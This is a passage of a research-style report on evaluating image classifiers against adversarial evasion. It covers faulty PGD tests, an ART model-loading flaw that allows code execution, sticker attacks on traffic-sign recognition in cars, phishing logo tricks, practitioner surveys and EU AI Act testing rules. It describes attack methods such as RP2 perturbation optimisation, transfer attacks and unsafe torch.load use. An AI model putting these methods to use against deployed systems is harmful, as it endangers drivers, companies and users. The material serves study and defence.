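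| Several deliberately different networks | 48% | 0% |
| Detector of unstable predictions | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression with a misleading final layer | 74–85% | 1% |
| Extra "reject" class for suspicious images | 75% | 3% |

The defence that combined several different networks had been tested with only ten steps of PGD, and increasing that to 100 reduced its accuracy to zero. These results don't show how often published tests are wrong, because the researchers mostly chose defences whose tests they already knew to be faulty. But the checks didn't raise false alarms on an undefended network or an adversarially trained one, where PGD worked properly.

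The checks were still needed with stronger standard attacks. Against defensive distillation, APGD left 99% accuracy with the cross-entropy loss and 0% with the DLR loss. Against the detector, it left 3% with cross-entropy and 68% with DLR. A tester who ran only one version could have overestimated a defense's accuracy under attack by as much as 99 percentage points.

### Raising the budget until accuracy reaches zero

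The easiest way to check an attack is to remove the limit on the perturbation. The attacker can then replace a photograph of a good screw with one of a bent screw, so a change that alters the label must exist unless the model gives every image the same label. If accuracy stays above zero, the attack has failed to find one. The check needs only one extra run and no knowledge of how the defence works.

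A failed check is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't give a corrected robust accuracy. Pintor and colleagues ran two versions of APGD, with no limit on the size of the change, on six published robust models. Each version failed on at least two of the ten images they tried per model, and on one model both failed on all ten. They call the published evaluations of these models unreliable. That may be too strong, because an unlimited attack can enter flat regions that it would never reach at 8/255. Passing the check doesn't prove much either, since a different attack might still find smaller changes.

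Some attacks fail before they start. HEART's *How to Simulate Black Box Attacks* runs HopSkipJump on ten aerial photographs, set to make only one attempt to find a mislabelled starting image. According to the log, the attack found no starting image for eight of the ten and returned the original photographs. The model labels eight of the ten correctly without an attack, so at least six of the failures were on correctly labelled photographs. A script that only counts correct labels would report a robust accuracy of at least 60%, even though the attack never started on those six.

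The guide prints these messages without comment. Its later targeted attack allows 100 attempts instead of one. Testers should read the log and check that the "adversarial" images differ from the originals. An average perturbation of exactly zero on the surviving images is a clear warning.

### Checking with a second library

Since implementations differ so much, it is useful to check a result with a second one. The screw manufacturer could repeat its PGD test in SecML-Torch, which has its own versions of several attacks and was still active in January. Both tests should use the same images, norm, budget, loss, step size, and number of steps and restarts, because many differences between libraries' results come from their default settings.

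If ART gives a robust accuracy of 41% and SecML-Torch gives 24%, the true value is at most 24%. The manufacturer should count an image as robust only if both attacks fail on it, as in AutoAttack, and then look for why the results differ.

Agreement between libraries is weaker evidence, because they can share a fault. All four libraries that Pintor and colleagues examined returned the last image PGD produced, so comparing any two of them wouldn't have exposed the problem. It helps to run the whole test on a model known to be weak, such as an undefended network. PGD should reduce an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to about 0% at a perturbation limit of 8/255. If it doesn't, the test is probably faulty.

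*Auto-ART* tries to automate more of this by combining its check for hidden gradients with more than 50 attacks in one open-source framework. It could catch mistakes that a busy tester would miss, but it is also more software to maintain and audit.

### A security flaw in ART's model loading

ART can also put the tester's computers at risk. NVD's *CVE-2026-31229 Detail* (2026), an entry dated 12 May 2026 in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw in all versions up to 1.20.1. It affects ART's component for Kubeflow, a system that runs machine-learning jobs on clusters of computers. The component loads model files with PyTorch's `torch.load` function but doesn't set the option `weights_only=True`, which restricts what a file may contain, so Python commands in a model file can run as soon as the component opens it.

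To exploit this flaw, an attacker has to place a malicious file in the storage that the testing pipeline reads, or change the setting for which file the pipeline loads. The attacker could then run any program on the machine doing the test. CVELogic's *CVE-2026-31229* reports that GitHub's advisory rates the flaw critical and that an attack needs no account and no action by a victim. Many organisations restrict who can write to their model storage, which would make an attack harder than that rating implies. Running ART's attacks from an ordinary Python script doesn't use the Kubeflow component.

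In May, OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-31229* (2026) listed no fix from ART's developers and no confirmed attacks. It recommends upgrading to a safe release, but none existed in June, when version 1.20.1 was still the newest. It also suggests adding the missing option to the code by hand, which is a small change. The safe setting has been PyTorch's default since version 2.6, so the danger should be greatest for installations with older PyTorch versions.

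Like the Kubeflow component, both HEART guides load their example model with `torch.load` and leave out the option. The model file comes with HEART, so the guides are probably safe to follow, but a user might well replace that file with a model downloaded from a stranger. Anyone testing such a model should set the option and run the test on a machine that holds no passwords or customer data.

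## Physical trials and attacks on deployed systems

Every attack described so far sets the exact pixel values that reach the classifier. Someone who wants a car to misread a stop sign can usually change only the sign. The weather, the camera and the rest of the car's software then affect whether that change causes a wrong decision.

### From faint noise to visible stickers

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes the obstacles to an attack in the physical world. The distance and angle to a road sign change as a car approaches, and the light can change too. The attacker can't alter the background, as ordinary digital attacks do. Printers get some colours wrong, and a camera may not register a faint change.

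Fine detail also disappears with distance. A US stop sign is about 76 cm across. If it spans 32 pixels in the camera's image, each pixel covers about 2.4 cm, and the camera blurs together any pattern finer than that. At twice the distance, each pixel covers 4.8 cm.

Physical attacks tend to use large, high-contrast patches. A black sticker on a white letter changes a small share of the pixels by nearly their full range, so high robust accuracy against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel is little evidence that a model will classify stickered objects correctly.

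Since people can see the patches, the attacker has to make them look harmless. Eykholt and colleagues made the ones they put on road signs look like graffiti. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) proposes putting a dotted sticker on the camera lens instead, so the attacker doesn't have to touch the sign.

### Optimising for many views at once

A perturbation computed from a single photograph may stop working when the camera moves. Eykholt and colleagues' method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), looks for one that works on average over many views. It minimises

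λ‖*M* · δ‖<sub>*p*</sub> + NPS + E<sub>*i*</sub> [ *J*(*f*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub> + *T*<sub>*i*</sub>(*M* · δ)), *y*\*) ]

Here *y*\* is the label the attacker wants and *J* is the loss for that label, so a lower value is better for the attacker. E<sub>*i*</sub> averages over images *x*<sub>*i*</sub> of the sign, which include real photographs from different positions and artificially cropped or brightened copies. *T*<sub>*i*</sub> rotates and scales the perturbation to match the sign in each image. The mask *M* is 1 where a sticker may go and 0 elsewhere, and λ sets the penalty for large changes. NPS penalises colours the printer can't reproduce.

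For example, sticker A might have a loss of 0.1 from the front and 3.0 from the side, while sticker B has a loss of 0.6 from both. With cross-entropy loss, A gives the wrong label a confidence of 0.90 from the front but only 0.05 from the side, and B gives it 0.55 from both. An attacker who optimised for the front view alone would choose A, but one who minimised the average loss over the two views would choose B, which works from both positions.

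### The stop-sign trials

Eykholt and colleagues trained two sign classifiers, one on US signs (91% clean accuracy) and one on German signs with US stop signs added (95.7%). They altered stop signs to try to make both classifiers label them as speed limit signs. They photographed each altered sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away. In separate drive-by tests, they filmed the signs from a car moving at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame.

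| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Read as the chosen speed limit, 15 positions | Read as the chosen speed limit, drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle changes on a full-size poster | US | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti words | US | 66.7% | – |
| Black and white stickers | US | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

These famous results came from a set-up that favored the attacker. The researchers had full access to both models and cropped every image around the sign by hand. When they cropped less carefully, the black and white stickers' success rate fell from 100% to 70% on the US classifier and from 80% to 60% on the German one. The US classifier still gave some wrong label in 90% of cases, and the German one in 100%. In the 15 still photographs of those stickers, the US classifier's confidence in the wrong speed limit never exceeded 0.79,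 so a car that ignored readings below 0.8 would have ignored all of those wrong readings.

Before a real car can label a sign, its detector has to find the sign in the scene. According to *Adversarial camera stickers*, another team soon showed that these stickers didn't fool the leading detectors. Eykholt and colleagues then reported an improved version that fooled one of them, YOLO. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign classifier in a car.

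### Thirty attacks on four production cars

A successful attack on one car doesn't show how common the weakness is. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at a security conference in February 2025. They studied hiding attacks, in which stickers stop the car from recognising a sign at all.

The team rebuilt three published attacks, including RP2, because none of the original code was public. They computed the stickers on two publicly available detectors and tried them on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, so these were transfer attacks. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits (one does both), which gives five combinations of car and sign. Testing each combination with three attacks and two detectors made 30 tests. The team ran each test three times,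 driving at 5 mph across an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons.

The attacks worked every time in two of the 30 tests, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition, and never worked in the other 28. That car still read speed-limit signs correctly under all six attacks. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks in the original papers.

Three runs can't rule out an attack that works occasionally, since one with a true success rate of 40% would fail all three 22% of the time. Wang and colleagues also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That estimate seems too high, because it includes every car sold by five brands, and they tested one model from each of four. They also judged success by whether the car displayed the sign to the driver in time, so the trial doesn't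 show how a car that brakes by itself would have behaved.

### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues think one major reason for the low success rate is that many cars store the signs they detect. They showed each car a sign for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. A hiding attack on such a car has to work during the whole approach, because a single clear view is enough for the car to store the sign.

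Memory has the opposite effect on an appearing attack, which makes a car see a sign that isn't there. Suppose the approach consists of *m* stretches, each long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and the attack has a probability *p* of working in each. Then

success when hiding a sign = *p*<sup>*m*</sup>

success when faking a sign = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*m*</sup>

With five stretches, a hiding attack that works 80% of the time in each stretch succeeds overall only 33% of the time, because it has to work in all five. An appearing attack has to work in only one, so a 20% success rate in each stretch gives it a 67% success rate overall.

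The researchers used a fuller version of this formula to re-score the three hiding attacks on stop signs, this time with full access to the detector.

| Attack | Average success across distances | Estimated success against a car with memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The values in the right-hand column may be too low because the formula treats the stretches as independent. A sticker that works at one distance may be more likely to work at the next.

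Memory can't be the whole explanation either, because the car without it also resisted all six attacks. The stickers may have transferred badly from public detectors to the unknown ones in the cars. The low speed probably also mattered, because it gave the cars far more time to get a clear view than they would have in traffic. The last 50 metres take 22 seconds at 5 mph but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. Hiding attacks might therefore work better on a real road than in this trial.

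### Signs that aren't there

Appearing attacks have done much better on production cars, as expected from the memory effect. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to make designs that people take for logos or street art but that sign-recognition systems classify as traffic signs. The designs succeeded 97% of the time against the systems of two leading car brands. Their success rate averaged 83.3% across a wider range of distances, angles, lighting and signs.

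The jump from 6.67% to 97% doesn't mean that cars became easier to fool, because Ma and colleagues tried to create signs, while Wang and colleagues tried to hide them. The 97% also covers only two systems and two types of sign, and the earlier trial showed that success on one car can be a poor predictor of the result on another. Other recent work uses conditions less like those on the road. For example, *The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested laboratory models on photographs of altered signs printed on A4 paper.

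An attacker who wants cars to brake for no reason could put up an ordinary stop sign. The only advantage of an optimised design is that people don't recognise it as a sign, and not every method achieves that. In a user study by Ma and colleagues, 68% of participants identified the designs from an earlier method as real traffic signs.

### Exercises are not incidents

Researchers carried out all of these trials. One source on what malicious attackers do is MITRE ATLAS, the US non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* counts 42 "real-world case studies" in it as of November 2025, though not all of them involve malicious attackers.

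PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* reproduces a case in which MITRE's red team (specialists who attack systems to find weaknesses) used a physical attack to try to make a commercial face identification service mistake one person for another. PromptRiskDB's *Microsoft Edge AI Evasion* describes a Microsoft team that set up an automated system to keep altering an image until a new product misclassified it. PromptRiskDB labels both cases as exercises. In its *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption*, a red team with access to the model and its data prepared adversarial inputs offline, then used them successfully against the production system.

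These cases show that skilled teams can make optimised attacks work against deployed products, but not that criminals do so. The number of cases in the catalogue can't measure how common such crimes are. In May 2026, Cunningham (2026) announced that ATLAS had added new case studies and a filter for "technique maturity", which should make it easier to separate proven threats from theoretical ones.

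### What phishers do to get past image classifiers

The best field evidence comes from phishing, where criminals copy a company's login page to steal passwords. Some security companies use image classifiers to spot the copied logos and layouts, so phishers have a strong motive to evade them.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) first searched the public AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports. The keyword "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They then examined a commercial phishing detector's logs for July 2022, focusing on the 40 websites that phishers copied most often. The detector had flagged 9,174 pages as uncertain. The team reviewed 4,600 of them, stopping when they had found 100 possible adversarial examples.

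Those 100 pages used simple tricks, and some used several. The most common were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20). Sixteen pages left out the company's name and 13 had no logo. None of these tricks requires computing a gradient, and phishers have used similar ones for decades to stop software from reading text in images.

But the method could easily have missed optimised attacks. An attack that worked perfectly would have produced a confident wrong answer, so the page would never have entered the "uncertain" pile. The reviewers also judged screenshots by eye, which is a poor way to find changes designed to be invisible. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be certain how the attackers made the pages. When they presented the work in February 2023, they answered "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether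 real attackers compute gradients.

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, avoided the first problem by starting from known phishing pages. They ran most of their seven detectors on 451,514 real phishing pages and reviewed 1,000 misses by hand for each of six detectors. For three of the four detectors that compare logos, most misses involved visible changes (55.5%, 73.6% and 76.0%). For the fourth, PhishZoo, the share was only 35.1%, but it flagged 94% of harmless pages as phishing, so its results are hard to interpret.

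For two detectors, the largest group of visible changes was outdated logos, which a phisher might have copied without intending to evade detection.

The remaining misses had logos that looked right. One detector, Phishpedia, recognises a logo if its similarity to a known one is at least 0.83. Of 206 such misses that Ji and colleagues examined more closely, 190 scored between 0.6 and 0.83. They say such near misses could indicate deliberate tuning, but a slightly blurred or resized copy could also score just below the threshold, so the scores alone are weak evidence.

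### Why a crude trick can be the better attack

Ji and colleagues also compared crude and optimised changes to logos. They took the login or main pages of 110 brands and gave them misspelt web addresses. Phishpedia caught 67.7% of the pages with their original logos, 58.3% with logos perturbed using PGD, and 11.4% with the logos removed. Removing a logo takes seconds, though an attack designed for Phishpedia's whole process might do better than this PGD test.

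A missing logo may also make victims suspicious, which could be why missing logos accounted for only 8.8% of Phishpedia's misses on real pages. Anyone testing a logo classifier should still include blurred, cropped and missing logos, because a test with small perturbations wouldn't show whether the classifier fails on them.

The rest of a deployed system also favours crude methods. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook fights spam in four layers. The first three look for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts and unusual activity, and only the last examines content such as images. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible. An attack that needs hundreds of quick queries would have trouble getting past the first layer, and even if it got through, the responses would be hard to interpret.

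Query counts are also a poor measure of how much human work an attack takes. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past seven detectors by editing their HTML code, the winning team of two used 320 queries and submitted its final entry on day 42, while a contestant working alone used 608 queries and finished on day 12. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said in 2022 that building a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious signature takes more work than computing an adversarial example. That may be less true now that AI agents can write much of the code.

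### A small threat or an unnoticed one

The small number of recorded attacks could mean that optimised attacks are rare. Attackers generally choose the easiest method that works, and crude tricks work. Physical attacks are also unreliable on cars whose software the attacker can't inspect. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats a claim from earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector. It doesn't add a new search for such evidence, and it concerns network traffic rather than images.

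The other possibility is that such attacks happen but people seldom notice or report them, since a successful evasion raises no alarm. Phishing victims report the stolen password rather than the classifier's error, and a company has little to gain from announcing that someone fooled its classifier. Users don't reliably spot the attacks either. In *It Doesn’t Look Like Anything to Me*, Hao, Diwan and colleagues tested optimised phishing pages on 150 people, who detected them at a rate of 0.59, barely better than guessing.

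For phishing, the first explanation seems more likely, because researchers have found many crude attacks that succeed and criminals have little reason to work harder. But the evidence is too weak to say how rare optimised attacks are, and it is weaker still for classifiers where a crude change would defeat the purpose, such as a face check with a guard watching. Surveys can add what practitioners have seen, but they also miss attacks that nobody noticed.

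### Data that could settle the question

A company could start by checking a random sample of the images its classifier accepted with confidence, not just the uncertain ones. It would need to keep the original files, because a screenshot or compressed copy can destroy a faint perturbation. Reviewers could then mirror each image or compress it slightly and see whether the label changes. The DINOv2 tests showed that this exposes many adversarial examples but few of those designed to survive such processing, so the company would need other checks too.

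The company would also have to measure how often its reviewers catch adversarial examples, by secretly planting known ones among the images. If reviewers caught every planted example and found no real attacks in a random sample of 10,000 images, the true attack rate would probably be below 0.03%. If they again found no real attacks but caught only one planted example in 20, the true rate could be as high as 0.6%.

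Query logs could provide separate evidence of query attacks, though not of transfer attacks.

Physical attacks leave an object behind, which makes them easier to confirm. Carmakers could compare the signs their cars detect with a map of known signs, then send someone to inspect places where several cars missed a sign or detected one that wasn't on the map. Most cases would probably turn out to be dirt, branches or mapping errors. If inspectors regularly found carefully placed stickers, the threat would be real and underreported. If they checked thousands of places and found none, that would be much stronger evidence that the threat is small than an incident database with few entries.

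## Surveys of practitioners and rules on testing

Few organisations seem to test their classifiers for evasion. Most of the evidence comes from interviews and surveys published between 2020 and 2023, and little of it is specific to images.

### Practitioners' answers from 2020 to 2023

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations, 18 of them large and 22 in security-sensitive fields such as finance and healthcare. Three organisations said they secured their machine learning systems against attack, 22 said they didn't, and the other three, all government bodies, gave no satisfactory answer. These answers concern securing systems rather than testing them, but only five of the 28 organisations had a working knowledge of such attacks, so most were not equipped to test for them.

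Evasion also ranked low among the organisations' worries. When the researchers asked which attack would hurt them most, ten organisations chose poisoning and two chose adversarial examples. (The published votes add up to 29, although each organisation could pick only one attack.) None chose physical adversarial examples, perhaps because none dealt with things like cars or drones.

Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, asked about testing more directly. They interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers recruited on the freelancing site Upwork, through an advertisement that didn't mention security. Only one had tested a model for weaknesses to attack, and none monitored deployed models for attacks. Nearly half hadn't heard of adversarial machine learning. Many tested their models in other ways, by measuring accuracy or trying odd inputs, and one promised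 colleagues a treat if they could break the model.

Even if those 21 people were a random sample, the true share of practitioners who test could be as high as 24%. Only two of them listed images among their data, and someone who forecasts sales has less reason to worry about evasion than someone who runs a face check.

The largest study, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), asked 139 practitioners about attacks they had seen. Of these, 24 said that their AI systems had been circumvented, but only three described evasion. One wrote about job applicants gaming a recruitment system. The other two described image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. The survey therefore contains no clear case of a deliberate attack on an image classifier.

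### What has changed since

A more recent survey, reported in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), covered 12 professionals, which is too few to show a trend. The researchers recruited some of them at a 2023 conference. Eight of the 12 had experience with neural networks, and only four of those eight saw potential security problems in convolutional networks.

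Kakkad and colleagues also report that people with a background in security worried more about attacks, while a background in machine learning made no significant difference. The p-values were 0.017 and 0.035 for the two questions about security, and 0.056 and 0.101 for the two about machine learning. With six such comparisons among 12 people, the contrast could easily be due to chance.

Practitioners clearly have more free help now. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues called for a public catalogue of attacks on machine learning, and MITRE ATLAS now provides one. ART is still widely downloaded, but a download doesn't show that anyone tested a model. Mindgard and other security companies have shifted their attention to language models, so testing of image classifiers may have barely increased.

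### Which barriers a free tool removes

In the 2020 interviews, 22 of 25 organisations said they lacked the right tools. (The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28, apparently because it includes the three that didn't answer properly.) But CleverHans and ART were already available for free, and Kumar and colleagues mention both. Many of these organisations probably didn't know about the tools or couldn't use them.

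| Barrier | What practitioners reported | What a free tool changes |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 22 of 25 organisations lacked the right ones (Kumar and colleagues) | Removes the price, if staff know that the tool exists |
| Skill | Research papers were hard to follow and apply (Mink and colleagues) | Supplies the attack, but not the judgement to choose a budget or notice a failed run |
| Time and money | Projects had short deadlines, and specialists were expensive (Mink and colleagues) | Saves programming time, but staff still have to prepare images and read results |
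| Responsibility | Only one of 21 people knew of a team in charge of such attacks (Mink and colleagues) | Nothing |
| Perceived threat | About half of 139 people thought an attack within a year unlikely (Grosse and colleagues) | Can show that an attack would work, but not that anyone will try it |

The last two barriers may matter most, because an organisation that sees no threat and has put nobody in charge won't look for a tool. Several people told Mink and colleagues that defending a model was a job for the security team, the IT department or the web developers. But the security team often had no contact with the people who built the models.

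Some practitioners had good reasons to see little threat from evasion. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, the most common argument against worrying about it was that outsiders couldn't reach the input data, which is sensible for a camera inside a locked factory. Others were mistaken. One person interviewed by Mink and colleagues believed that an attacker would first have to break into the company's servers, even though customers could already use its models through an endpoint. Running HopSkipJump once through that endpoint with a free tool could show that no break-in is needed.

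False confidence is another obstacle. In 15 interviews for *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Bieringer and colleagues (2021) found nine people who believed techniques they already used worked as defences. Kumar and colleagues found security analysts who assumed models built with PyTorch or TensorFlow were secure against attack by default.

None of these studies compared organisations with and without access to a free tool, so they can't show whether access changes what organisations do. The closest evidence is a second study by Kakkad and colleagues, in which students attacked a model in a security game and then filled in a questionnaire. The game raised their interest, but it dealt with poisoning, and students' interest is weak evidence of what a company will do. Researchers could test the effect directly by offering a tool to a random half of a group of companies and checking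 six months later how many in each half had tested a model and fixed something.

### How far to trust the answers

Practitioners can report only the attacks they noticed, and some misunderstand the questions. Grosse and colleagues included a made-up attack in their survey, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training. Participants rated it less relevant than the real attacks, but some still reported high concern. At least five of the 49 people who explained why they considered evasion irrelevant talked about training data, which evasion doesn't change.

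Recruitment also affects the results. Grosse and colleagues recruited some of their participants from an online community for ART users, which probably makes practitioners look better informed than they are and may help explain why 28.7% claimed to know about adversarial machine learning. Mink and colleagues' freelancers could bias the results the other way, since large companies with their own attack teams may seldom hire through Upwork.

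Surveys by security vendors need even more caution, because a company that sells tests gains from reporting that few organisations test or that many have suffered attacks, and it may survey mainly its own contacts. Even the 2020 interviews came from Microsoft, which sells machine learning services and security software, although the paper's recommendations are mostly for more research.

### The European Union's duty to resist attacks

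The law may push some organisations to test, even if few do so by choice. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes remote face recognition and many medical devices. *Article 15*, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires these systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, and the article names adversarial examples and model evasion among them. It doesn't specify a particular attack to test with, a perturbation budget or a pass mark.

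The article uses the term "robustness" differently from machine learning researchers. Its paragraph on robustness covers errors and faults, while adversarial examples come under cybersecurity. The robustness tests in machine learning papers are therefore mainly evidence for the cybersecurity requirement. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues try to bridge this gap between law and machine learning and identify shortcomings in the provisions.

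The duty doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, partly because the technical standards were late. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, such as remote face recognition, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

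A hospital's pneumonia classifier will probably count as high-risk, but the screw manufacturer's probably won't, because the regulation's preamble says that AI used only for quality control unrelated to safety isn't a safety component. Many organisations that could test with a free tool will therefore have no duty under Article 15 to do so.

### A draft standard with few details

A technical standard could make "appropriate" measurable. In May 2026, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published a draft for this part of the law, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), also known as prEN 18282. Its clause on adversarial testing covers choosing relevant attacks, designing the test and stating what the attacker knows. Other clauses cover acceptance criteria and documentation. DIN, the German standards body, says on its project page, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), that the document provides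 "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure is adequate.

Those criteria are unlikely to include a figure such as 60% robust accuracy at 4/255. The draft covers every kind of AI system, and its clause on acceptance criteria is less than a page long. It probably leaves the numbers to the system's maker.

The public comment period in Germany ended on 15 July 2026, according to DIN. CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to save time by letting standards for the AI Act skip the usual final vote if the consultation went well. Any comments could then be addressed only in the next version, so the first edition might come out unchanged even if testers complained that the acceptance criteria were vague.

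### Voluntary guidance from NIST and OWASP

In the United States, the main general guide is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. It is voluntary, and *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* contrasts it with the EU's binding duties. Under the first version, from 2023, organisations should evaluate and document the security and resilience of their AI systems, but they choose the attack, budget and pass mark themselves. NIST's separate taxonomy of attacks defines terms for such a test but sets no pass mark.

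The most practical instructions come from OWASP, a non-profit known for its guides to web security. Its *AI security testing* tells the tester to start with what an attacker could realistically do. Human checks, anomaly detectors and camera quality limit the changes an attacker can make, and the tester derives the perturbation budget from those limits. If the attacker can only put a sticker on one part of an object, the tester can allow changes of any size within that area.

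The search then has up to four stages. The tester runs a white-box attack if a real attacker could get the model's weights, then a black-box attack, then a transfer attack from a substitute model, and finally tries common-sense changes such as rotating the image. OWASP mentions PGD and Square Attack as examples but doesn't require either. The tester can stop after finding a harmful input that an attacker could realistically use, and should otherwise continue for as long as a likely attacker would.

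In OWASP's example, a model estimates a horse's age from a photograph. The tester skips the white-box attack because an outsider is very unlikely to get the weights, and the black-box attack finds nothing harmful. But a public collection of horse photographs exists, and the likely attacker is an expert with several days to spare. The tester therefore trains a substitute model, attacks it with PGD and finds an image that also fools the real model in a harmful way, so the real model fails the test.

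OWASP sets a pass mark of a kind, based on harm rather than robust accuracy. Suppose an attack fools the screw classifier on 900 of 1,000 images, but only by changing the label from "scratched" to "bent". If the factory throws away both kinds, the errors are harmless and the classifier could pass. If the attack instead made one bent screw look good, in a way that a saboteur could repeat on the production line, the classifier could fail despite a robust accuracy of 99.9%. Neither Mindgard's risk score nor a RobustBench ranking distinguishes between these cases.

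OWASP's advice on tools is less reliable. Its popularity figures date from 2024, and it still lists MXNet among the frameworks that ART supports, although ART dropped MXNet in 2025. OWASP also recommends DeepSec, an academic test platform. Cinà and colleagues cite a 2019 critique of DeepSec when they warn that libraries often rewrite attacks without checking them against the original code.

### A free tool's report as evidence of compliance

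Article 15 doesn't say which tools a company must use. The guide *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists recorded robustness test reports among the ways to show compliance with the law. A report from a free tool could therefore count as evidence, depending on what it contains.

A hospital that tested its pneumonia classifier with ART would need to show that it attacked the version doctors use, with X-rays like its own. It would also have to explain why it chose its attacker, attacks and budget, and state what result it had decided in advance to accept. ART can produce the accuracy figures and Dioptra can record the settings, but only the hospital can explain those choices. The hospital should also report its checks for failed attacks, because Cinà and colleagues warn against relying on ready-made attack code in regulatory settings without validating it.

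A score from a hosted lab would be much weaker evidence if it came without an attack budget or the number of images, as in Mindgard's demonstration, because an inspector couldn't tell what the model had withstood.

Even a thorough test report would cover only part of the duty under Article 15, which also calls for measures to detect and respond to attacks where appropriate. A hospital would have to document those measures separately.
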